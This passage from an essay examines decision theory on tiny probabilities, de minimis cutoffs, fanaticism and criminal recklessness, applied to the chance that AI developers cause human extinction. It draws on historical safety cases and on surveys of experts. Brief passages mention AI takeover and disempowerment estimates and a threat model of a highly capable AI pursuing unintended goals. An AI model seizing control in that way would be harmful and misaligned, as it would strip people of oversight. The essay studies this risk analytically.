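Defenders can reply that outcomes should count as different only if one is better than the other. If the 200 ways of killing everyone are equally bad, they then count as a single outcome, with a probability of 1 percent again. This reply fails when every outcome has a slightly different value. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points to lotteries in which every outcome is improbable and none of them should be ignored. An example is a dart that might land anywhere on a board, with a different prize at every point.

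In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) formulate a better version, called tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. It involves ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends, each with a total probability equal to the cutoff. The dart's middling prizes all still count, however finely they are divided, and so does nearly all of a 1 percent chance of extinction. Pruss (2022) would keep the improbable extremes but reduce their values, so that a fantastic prize counts as a merely large one.

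Tail discounting still treats a gamble differently depending on when someone evaluates it. Under Buffon's cutoff, a one-in-5,000 chance of a prize counts, but a one-in-four chance of getting that gamble does not, because the overall chance of the prize is then one in 20,000. So a person may treat the chance as worthless today, knowing that he might value it tomorrow. Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit him with a "money pump", a series of offers that leaves him paying for something he could have kept for free. She considers this one of the hardest problems for every version of the principle.

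### A million small risks

Alexander's roulette machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its victim, which is below Buffon's cutoff. An owner who considers each use separately would therefore ignore the risk every time and never find a reason to stop. If he uses the machine on a million people, one after another, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 percent. After two million uses, that chance is about 86 percent.

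Buffon's own example has the same weakness. A man who faces a one-in-10,000 chance of death every day has about a 3.6 percent chance of dying within the year. He may be sensible not to worry about the risk on a given day, but the risk over a year is probably high enough that he should write a will.

In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith's view by raising a problem about sequences of choices. Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The owner of the machine would then have to consider the 63 percent chance that his whole series of games kills someone. Likewise, a company that released one risky AI system after another would have to consider the combined risk of all its releases.

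This repair is sensible, but with it a cutoff excludes much less than it seemed to. A car trip with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody is negligible by itself, but a million such trips together carry a chance of nearly 10 percent. Driving in general would therefore need a justification, as it does under a balancing test.

It is also unclear whose choices to add together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many separate defense systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores his own chance of success, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though firing together would almost certainly have stopped it. To choose correctly, an operator has to consider what distant strangers are doing, even if he can't influence them.

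Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, restate the problem as a choice between applying the de minimis principle to each risk alone (locally) and applying it to all risks together (globally). If people apply it locally, the risks they ignore can add up to a disaster. If they apply it globally, they need to know and add up far more than ordinary people can, and the principle no longer saves them any effort. Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend it as useful in practical risk analysis. It may well be, but ignoring many small risks can still make the total badly wrong, just as rounding down a million small debts would.

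### At the edge of the cutoff

A fixed cutoff makes trivial differences in probability decisive. Under Buffon's figure, a 0.0101 percent chance of extinction counts as 808,000 expected deaths and a 0.0099 percent chance counts as none. No estimate of such a risk could be precise enough to tell the two apart. Defenders can say that the cutoff is vague, like the line between short and tall. This removes the sudden jump, but it gives less guidance in the cases where people disagree.

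One reply is that whether people may ignore a risk should depend, roughly, on how abnormal it would be for the harm to happen, rather than on its probability. The philosopher Martin Smith defends this view in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Winning a lottery is very improbable, but it isn't abnormal, since some ticket has to win. On this view, people presumably couldn't ignore the risk from the roulette machine either, because the fatal result is as normal as any other. It is much harder to say whether extinction caused by a new technology would be abnormal.

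A simple cutoff also implies that using the roulette machine for no benefit is exactly as good as leaving it alone. Defenders can let the ignored probabilities break ties, which makes the pointless use worse. But Alexander's player enjoys the game, so there is no tie to break, and the cutoff still favors playing.

Breaking ties this way can also lead people to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and, for simplicity, a cutoff of 3 percent:

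- Ticket A pays $10 for the numbers 1 to 50 and $100 for 51.
- Ticket B pays $10 for the numbers 1 to 49 and $100 for 50 or 51.

Neither pays anything for higher numbers. B never pays less than A, and it pays more if the number is 50. But the $100 prize has a probability of only 1 percent with A and 2 percent with B, so the rule excludes it from both. A then has 50 winning numbers out of the remaining 99, for an expected value of about $5.05, and B has 49 out of 98, for an expected value of $5. These values aren't tied, so the rule ranks A above B.

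One could ignore improbable events instead of improbable prizes. Kosonen shows that someone who follows this rule can prefer gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The devil's trades

These problems might suggest that every probability should count in proportion to its size. Beckstead and Thomas test that idea with a series of trades. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999. Each trade looks too good to refuse, because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of 1 percent.

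| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must do at least one of the following:

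- It may be **reckless**. For any sure gain, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize that is worth giving up the sure gain to pursue at that probability.
- It may be **timid**. In some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in the probability of getting it.
- It may be **non-transitive**. One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

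"Reckless" here means willing to chase long shots, not consciously disregarding an unjustifiable risk. Other philosophers call nearly the same thing fanaticism, and this section uses that word from here on. A fanatic in this sense can be extremely cautious. Someone who is fanatical about losses would accept a guaranteed harm, however bad, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one, and would probably be less willing than anyone to risk human extinction. People can also be reckless in the legal sense without chasing long shots, like the man who fires a revolver for fun.

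A cutoff is a form of timidity, and it ends the devil's trades surprisingly late. A person who otherwise maximizes expected years of life but uses Buffon's cutoff will accept about 9,200 trades. By then he has a 99.99 percent chance of dying that night. He would then refuse the next trade even if it multiplied his prize by a trillion.

Another timid view is that value has an upper limit, so after enough happy years, more of them hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas test this with a coin toss. If it lands heads, prospect A gives ten billion years of happy life and prospect B gives 10^80. If it lands tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. If ten billion years is already close enough to the limit, this view implies that A is better, because avoiding the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

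Beckstead and Thomas are even more skeptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since each additional year of suffering seems as bad as the one before. To use such a limit to dismiss the risk of extinction, a developer would have to claim that, well before the eight billionth death, each further death starts to matter less.

They also argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose it is changed so that a winning draw saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. The new raffle is clearly better. A second change, after which a winning draw saves 100,000 lives or, in the unlucky 1 percent, 998, is clearly an improvement too. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an unimaginably large number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to prefer the original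 raffle, in which case it has to reject at least one of the improvements.

### In defense of fanaticism

Fanaticism has its own problems. A fanatic values the St. Petersburg game more than any prize it can pay, so however much he wins, he will be disappointed and would give up his winnings to play again. Kosonen shows that fanatics, too, are vulnerable to money pumps. Fanaticism also supports the reasoning behind Pascal's wager, because if a tiny chance of some huge finite prize beats a sure gain, the same chance of an infinite prize should beat it too.

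Even so, Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or fund an attempt to simulate brains on computers. The simulation is probably physically impossible, but it would allow an immense number of valuable lives if it worked. Fanatics fund the simulation if the possible benefit is large enough.

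According to Wilkinson, people who disagree must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their choices. Often they will fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more. Their choices must also depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

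That last claim is the most surprising. A small example, based on a version that Kosonen presents, shows how it works. A rescuer can save one person for certain or take a 10 percent chance of saving eleven. Her choice doesn't affect how many other people survive on a distant planet. If her risky rescue would succeed, none of them survive. If it would fail, between one and ten survive, and each number has an overall probability of 9 percent.

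If she plays safe, there is a 10 percent chance of one survivor across both places and a 9 percent chance of each total from two to eleven. If she takes the risk, there is a 10 percent chance of eleven survivors and a 9 percent chance of each total from one to ten. Both options therefore give at least a 9 percent chance of every total from one to eleven. They differ only in the remaining 1 percent, when the safe option leaves one survivor and the risky one leaves eleven, so the risky option is plainly better.

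If the distant planet is irrelevant to what she should do, the risky rescue must also be better without it. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people, or to any smaller probability if enough people would be saved. To avoid fanaticism, one has to say that the distant planet matters or that the risky rescue isn't better even when both places count.

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found a flaw in this defense. A second coin game that always pays one life less than the St. Petersburg game at the same odds is obviously worse, so two copies of it, one here and one far away, should be worse than two copies of the original. But Russell shows that one can link the results so that the two pairs save the same total number of lives every time. So distant events can't always be irrelevant, unless a game that pays less at the same odds can be just as good.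 Kosonen concludes that the debate over fanaticism is unresolved.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a way to resist the mugger without a cutoff. His rule requires people to choose one option over another only when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. On its own, this rule settles few choices. But people are always uncertain about how well the rest of the world will go, and that uncertainty can change how the options compare, as the distant planet did for the rescuer. Tarsney shows that, with enough uncertainty, the rule supports many ordinary bets with a higher expected value. It doesn't require anyone to take a bet whose advantage depends on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff.

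### Where 1 percent falls

Most of the probabilities in this debate are far smaller than the ones people discuss for AI. The expected deaths below are based on the assumption that extinction would kill eight billion people.

| Probability | Where it comes from | Compared with 1% | Expected deaths from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's cutoff | 20 trillion times smaller | 0.000004 |
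| 1 in a million | Frequent cutoff at US agencies, for a lifetime's risk | 10,000 times smaller | 8,000 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet's cutoff | About 1,400 times smaller | 55,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's cutoff | 100 times smaller | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 10 times smaller | 8 million |
| 1% | Illustration | Equal | 80 million |
| 10% | Nanda's minimum estimate for extinction from AI | 10 times larger | 800 million |

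Buffon's cutoff is the highest of the four, but a 1 percent chance of extinction is a hundred times larger, and even a 0.1 percent chance is ten times larger. A developer who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his system will kill everyone therefore can't dismiss that chance as one only a fanatic would take seriously. Häggström compares this risk to a taxi driver's offer to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Passengers can refuse that offer without a theory of tiny probabilities.

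The same point counts against a legal minimum probability of 5 percent, which Simons uses as an illustration and which is 500 times Buffon's figure. Such a minimum might still be good law for other reasons, but the idea that some chances are too small to matter does not support it.

If a probability cutoff is low enough to be plausible, most everyday precautions will still be justified under it. Kokotajlo observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018) that it is hard to find a view that dismisses efforts to prevent extinction without also dismissing seatbelts and safer nuclear reactors.

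At the other extreme, Häggström would not object to a one-in-10^30 chance that a new AI model ends civilization, and thinks crossing a street is more likely to set off a global catastrophe. If only people now alive count, we can reach the same conclusion without ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, because eight billion deaths at those odds come to far less than a trillionth of one expected death.

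A developer's claims about benefits may be more vulnerable to a cutoff. Suppose he defends a 1 percent chance of extinction by saying that his system has a one-in-a-quintillion chance of making 10^30 happy lives possible. The expected benefit is a trillion lives, against 80 million expected deaths. But the probability of the benefit is below every cutoff in the table, and the defense works only if a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a substantial chance of killing everyone.

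Kosonen describes a worse bargain, in which Satan offers to flip a coin. If it lands on heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He will repeat the offer up to 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands on heads is one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros. Pascal, who maximizes expected utility, accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

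Most of the benefits that AI companies promise, such as cures for common diseases, are not long shots of this kind. A developer who sincerely thinks there is a 30 percent chance of curing cancer can weigh that chance against the risks without being a fanatic. The same standard applies to critics of AI. An argument based on a one-in-a-quintillion chance of losing 10^30 future lives is as doubtful as a developer's appeal to an equally remote benefit, but a 1 percent chance of killing the people alive today is large enough to avoid this objection.

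## When is a risk substantial if nobody knows its probability?

A developer could agree that a 1 percent chance of extinction is too large to ignore and still deny that anybody knows the chance is 1 percent. Even Häggström, who thinks the leading AI companies are taking an unacceptable risk, concedes that there are no reliable estimates of it.

Suppose a man finds a revolver, doesn't check whether it is loaded, and fires it at an acquaintance for fun. He doesn't know how likely the gun was to be loaded, but that doesn't excuse him. Now suppose he finds an unfamiliar remote control and presses a button. He doesn't know how likely the button is to set off a bomb either, but nobody would call him reckless. The difference is that he knows guns are often loaded, but has no reason to connect the remote control with a bomb. So when the probability is unknown, whether a risk is substantial depends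 on the person's reason for suspecting danger.

### Known odds, disputed odds and no agreed method

The odds with a six-shot revolver and one round are known, but the odds with benzene are disputed. Scientists can count leukemia cases among heavily exposed workers, but they may disagree about how to extrapolate to lower doses. For extinction from AI, people don't even agree on a method. It has never happened, so there is no frequency to look up, and no accepted theory allows anyone to calculate its probability. Uncertainty is called deep when the evidence doesn't establish a single probability, or even a method for finding one. The term can cover both low-dose benzene and AI extinction, though the uncertainty about AI is much deeper.

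A risk can be substantial even if nobody knows its probability. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident that a new system is harmless, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. She should put the chance of extinction at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01, or 1 percent. That is 80 million expected deaths, the same as if she knew the chance was 1 percent. Uncertainty can also lower an estimate. If someone tells her that the chance is 10 percent, but she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that he is right and is sure the system is harmless if he is wrong, her own estimate should be 1 percent.

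A known 1 percent risk and an uncertain 1 percent risk do differ if the engineer runs the system repeatedly. With a known, independent 1 percent chance each time, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty runs is about 18 percent. In her case it is about 9 percent, because the system is probably harmless however often she runs it. After twenty safe runs, she should put the chance of catastrophe on the next one at about 0.13 percent. AI companies can make a similar argument from the models they have already released. But the engineer ran the same system every time, and a new model may be much more capable than the last.

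### Calculations that might be wrong

Very low estimates have a special problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, they are giving the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

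P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a calculation yields a risk of one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 percent if it is. The possibility of error adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which makes the total risk about ten thousand times the calculated figure. Having somebody else check the argument might change that total a lot, while refining the calculation until it yields one in a trillion would hardly change it.

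An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that didn't include radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. As for arithmetic, hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful.

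The chance of error may therefore be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A paper can also be wrong without being retracted.

A mistake could make most estimates too high as easily as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high and could be far too low, so allowing for mistakes raises it. Allowing for mistakes hardly changes middling estimates, but it lowers extremely high ones, so someone who offers a proof that AI will almost certainly kill everyone should also allow for a flaw in it.

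One can also object, correctly, that the formula applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues could be wrong. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the original one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still brings the total risk in the example to about one in a million.

The weakest part of the method is the 1 percent figure for the risk if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use for the colliders. A bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and most frightening stories about new machines are false. A physicist who thought a disaster absurd before reading any calculation would use a figure far below 1 percent. Ord and colleagues reply that he needs an argument for his low figure, which is fair, but the 1 percent figure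 needs one too.

People can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding independent ones. If a second argument in the example also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. This works only if the two arguments are independent, since arguments that depend on the same theory can fail together.

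Under structure B, a risk of extinction is too small to count only if its probability is below one in 800 billion. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, then by the formula, the probability of extinction given a flaw would have to be about one in a billion or less. Few safety arguments could support a figure that low. So once there is some credible way for a technology to kill everyone, the risk will almost always exceed B's minimum, and the developer will have to justify it.

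### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider whether it would end the world. A fission bomb would be hot enough to fuse light nuclei, and Edward Teller suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Robert Oppenheimer took a train from Los Alamos to Michigan to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton, who drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret.

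Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they tried to exaggerate the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst temperature, which the bombs then planned could not reach. In their 1946 report, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they called for more work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

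Häggström treats that last sentence as evidence that the people in charge went ahead without knowing the test was safe. He compares it with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model as "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and called for further research. The comparison is a good one, but the Los Alamos report dates from 1946, the year after the first test in July 1945. Although it may describe earlier work, its wording doesn't prove what anyone believed on the day of the test.

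The report gives no probability of catastrophe. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, and turning it into odds would require a judgment about how wrong the physics might be. Yet in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton was supposed to have said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. With about 2.3 billion people alive, three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. (AI researchers have since borrowed Compton's name for a proposed "Compton constant".)

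It is doubtful that the calculation ever existed. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theory team at Los Alamos, about it. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) reports that Bethe thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. According to Nautilus, it is also doubtful how much of the interview took place, since many of its quotations closely repeat Compton's 1956 memoir. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives a different figure, one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent still takes the reported figure seriously because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with the human race.

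Bethe said the ignition of the air was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. In the notation above, he meant that P(X | A) was zero, and he was right about the air. But the yield of the later Castle Bravo test was two and a half times the middle of its predicted range, and experts from the same laboratory had made that prediction. Someone who could not check the physics, and knew only that the experts were confident, would have had reason to want a larger margin than 1.6, even at a temperature the experts thought they could not reach.

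### The killer strangelet

Kent's main subject was the Brookhaven collider, which opened in 2000. Critics feared that it might create a strangelet that would destroy the Earth, as opponents of CERN's collider later did. A panel of four physicists reported that theory "firmly excluded" the disaster, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Physicists at CERN also concluded that Brookhaven's collider was safe. Their verdict is a little more persuasive because a delay at Brookhaven might have helped CERN's competing program, though they were planning similar collisions themselves.

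Both groups also argued from astronomy. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon with enormous energy for billions of years, and it would not have survived if such collisions often made killer strangelets. The groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk. They gave several bounds because the results depended on how strangelets would behave.

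| Bound on the risk over ten years | Whose | Expected deaths at the bound, with 6 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Brookhaven panel, first version, cautious assumptions | 600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Brookhaven panel, revised version, cautious assumptions | 60,000 |
| 1 in 50 million | CERN group, main bound | 120 |

In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that a bound of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group said its bound meant that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, though the bound would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time.

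Kent proposed judging a bound by asking whether you would go ahead if you knew the risk was exactly that large. Multiplying the CERN bound by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths. Kent thought the government would never have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound could not be reassuring enough by itself. The head of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". Kent compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an accident that kills around five people to about one in a million a year. Treating expected deaths the same way would limit the chance of killing everyone to about one in a quadrillion (10^15) a year, before counting future generations.

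These criticisms don't show that the collider was dangerous. A bound of one in 50 million means that the astronomical evidence can't exclude a risk that large, and the real risk may be zero. Kent thought it was exactly zero if current theory was right, and the panel fell back on that theory after he complained. It also dropped the comforting language, said it was not trying to decide what bound was acceptable, and admitted that the astronomical bounds might all fail. Kent (2000) explained in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they would fail if strangelets had particular unfortunate properties. In 2003, Brookhaven's website still sent readers to the panel's first version.

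Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the astronomical argument. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, every observer would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but an expert safety report had contained an error that nobody noticed for years.

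CERN's later and more powerful collider had a better safety case. It rested on three arguments: that any black holes would evaporate; that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, so stars would stop them; and that the age of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous kinds. Each argument covers some of the cases left open if the one before it fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the people who made this case later spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. That figure may describe the risk if the physics is right, but nobody can be that certain of the physics.

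### What the AI estimates measure

The physicists had equations to work from, but estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are mostly judgments, and they depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

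The question didn't mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered diseases also counted, and it combined extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent. The sample was also a poor guide to expert opinion in general, because few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible and the organizers chose whom to invite. One critic added that attendees had received memos arguing for particular priorities before the survey, although that complaint applies more to the questions about where to spend money.

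The best-known survey of AI researchers covers a broader group. AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, defends its methods in an *FAQ* and lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals took part, about 15 percent of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group answered a narrower question about the same outcome caused by human *inability to control* advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The two medians can't both be right, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The narrower question's wording seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

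Forecasters have given the lowest figures. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The middle 90 percent of nonzero answers from the experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, a ratio of almost 400,000 to one.

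| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome from inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
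| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The probability of AI disempowering humanity can be very different from the probability of it causing extinction. One AI safety researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35 percent and mostly agrees with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. These figures imply about a 9 percent chance of extinction from such a takeover. The 9 percent is the relevant figure for recklessness about killing everyone, though permanently losing control of the world would also be a grave harm.

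### Are the numbers worth having?

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate how often asteroids strike from past impacts, but there is no comparable class of events for AI, and no theory from which to deduce the answer. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events like this one. If humanity survives the century, the forecaster who said 0.01 percent and the one who said 10 percent could both claim to be right. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs better reasons than these estimates to restrict what people may do.

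In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they argued that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would produce superintelligence. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defense, and someone can support strengthening it without estimating the chance of extinction.

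Their criticism of the figures is largely correct, and the researchers' two inconsistent medians are good evidence for it. Forecasters can partly answer it by asking about outcomes that can be checked soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 percent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. But only one of those scenarios can happen, so the predicted difference can't be checked directly, and an accurate forecast about cybercrime is weak evidence that the same forecasters are right about extinction.

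Not knowing a risk's probability doesn't free a decision-maker from having to estimate it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Because doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers may have only imprecise and contested expert judgments to rely on. A developer who releases a system has in effect decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not he has written down a probability.

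If estimates are too unreliable to justify a figure of 10 percent, they are also too unreliable to justify a developer's claim that the risk is tiny, such as one in ten million. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as a limit on what governments may impose, and much weaker as a defense for someone who creates the danger.

### Acting without an agreed number

The simplest response is to pick one best-guess credence and use it like any other probability. Suppose a developer's system would bring benefits worth 70 million lives, and he settles on a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. That makes 40 million expected deaths, so the benefits outweigh the risk. At 1 percent, the expected deaths rise to 80 million and the benefits no longer outweigh them. Using a single credence forces people to say what they believe and lets others criticize it. But the verdict can depend on a difference between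 0.5 and 1 percent that nobody could defend.

A second approach is to use a range. Our developer might say that the evidence allows anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, or from 8 million to 800 million expected deaths. He then needs a rule for choosing:

- Under a worst-case rule, he uses 10 percent and must not proceed.
- Under a permissive rule, he may proceed if any credence in the range would justify it, and 0.1 percent does.
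- Under a mixed rule, he gives each end of the range some weight. He may proceed only if the 10 percent figure gets less than about 8 percent of the weight.

A range of probabilities reflects the evidence better than a single number, but much of the disagreement then becomes about which rule to apply to the range. Under the worst-case rule, one high estimate can decide the outcome, so whoever chooses which estimates are reasonable enough to include has great power. And if refusing to build the system might also lead to a catastrophe, that option has a worst case to consider too.

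The other response is to put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. Kent similarly advised physicists to get agreement on acceptable risk bounds in advance and to have experts with no stake in the experiment check whether it met them. Who bears the burden can decide a case, as when the Supreme Court placed it on OSHA and struck down the agency's strict benzene limit.

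If the burden of proof applied to everything, nobody could do anything, because you can't prove even that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible way for the pencil to do it, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This suggests that critics should first have to describe a credible mechanism, much as the German court asked of the collider's opponents, and that the developer should then have to answer it. For AI, the usual mechanism is a system much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend. One may doubt that this will happen, but it is much more specific than the worry about the pencil.

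A burden of proof also needs a standard. Suppose the developer must show that the risk is below one in a million, and his safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. He must then show that the risk would be under 0.1 percent even if the argument failed. Few people could do that with a single argument, so a rule this strict would in practice either require several independent arguments or prohibit the project. A risk limit of 1 percent would be much easier to meet.

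Of the three responses, putting the burden of proof on the developer seems best for licensing or regulation, because the developer knows most about the system and can pay for the research. It still relies on probabilities, since someone has to decide when the proof is good enough. It also can't simply be moved into a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. But the prosecution has to prove what the defendant believed, and jurors might be certain that he thought extinction was a real possibility even if they have no idea how likely it is.

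### Whose probability?

Alexander and Ferzan think recklessness depends on the risk as the defendant estimates it. A driver who speeds around a blind curve, believing that a car may be coming, is just as culpable if the road turns out to be empty. They argue there is no other good way to measure risk. Someone who knew everything would know whether the harm would happen, so for her its probability would be 0 or 1. Any probability in between requires ignoring some facts, and they see no principled way to choose which ones except by using the defendant's beliefs.

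The legal scholar Prendergast replies that they exaggerate how arbitrary the alternatives are, because people share a practical idea of risk that doesn't depend on one person's beliefs. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek would use the highest probability that a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence available to the defendant. Under his approach, jurors in an AI case would have to consider the surveys, the safety tests and whatever else the developer had seen.

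The strongest cases for the critics involve people who think they are taking a risk when they aren't. Robinson imagines a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv after watching news reports of violence. He believes he is putting them in serious danger, but the fighting is all in Ramallah. Under Alexander and Ferzan's view, he is reckless. Some critics would convict him only if his belief was reasonable. But they would still convict someone who overestimated a risk if it was unjustifiable even on a reasonable estimate. A developer who believed the chance of extinction was 30 percent when the evidence supported 3 percent could still be reckless if a 3 percent risk was unjustifiable.

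Requiring a reasonable belief does little about people who underestimate a danger, like the confident driver. The critics who want this requirement would also call him negligent at most, because they would add it to recklessness and still require awareness.

If a developer says in public that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe but tells his friends it is 10 percent, then under Alexander and Ferzan's view jurors should judge him at 10 percent. Under the critics' view, jurors would also ask whether 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. Since so many researchers give figures of that size, he would have trouble convincing jurors that his own was absurd.

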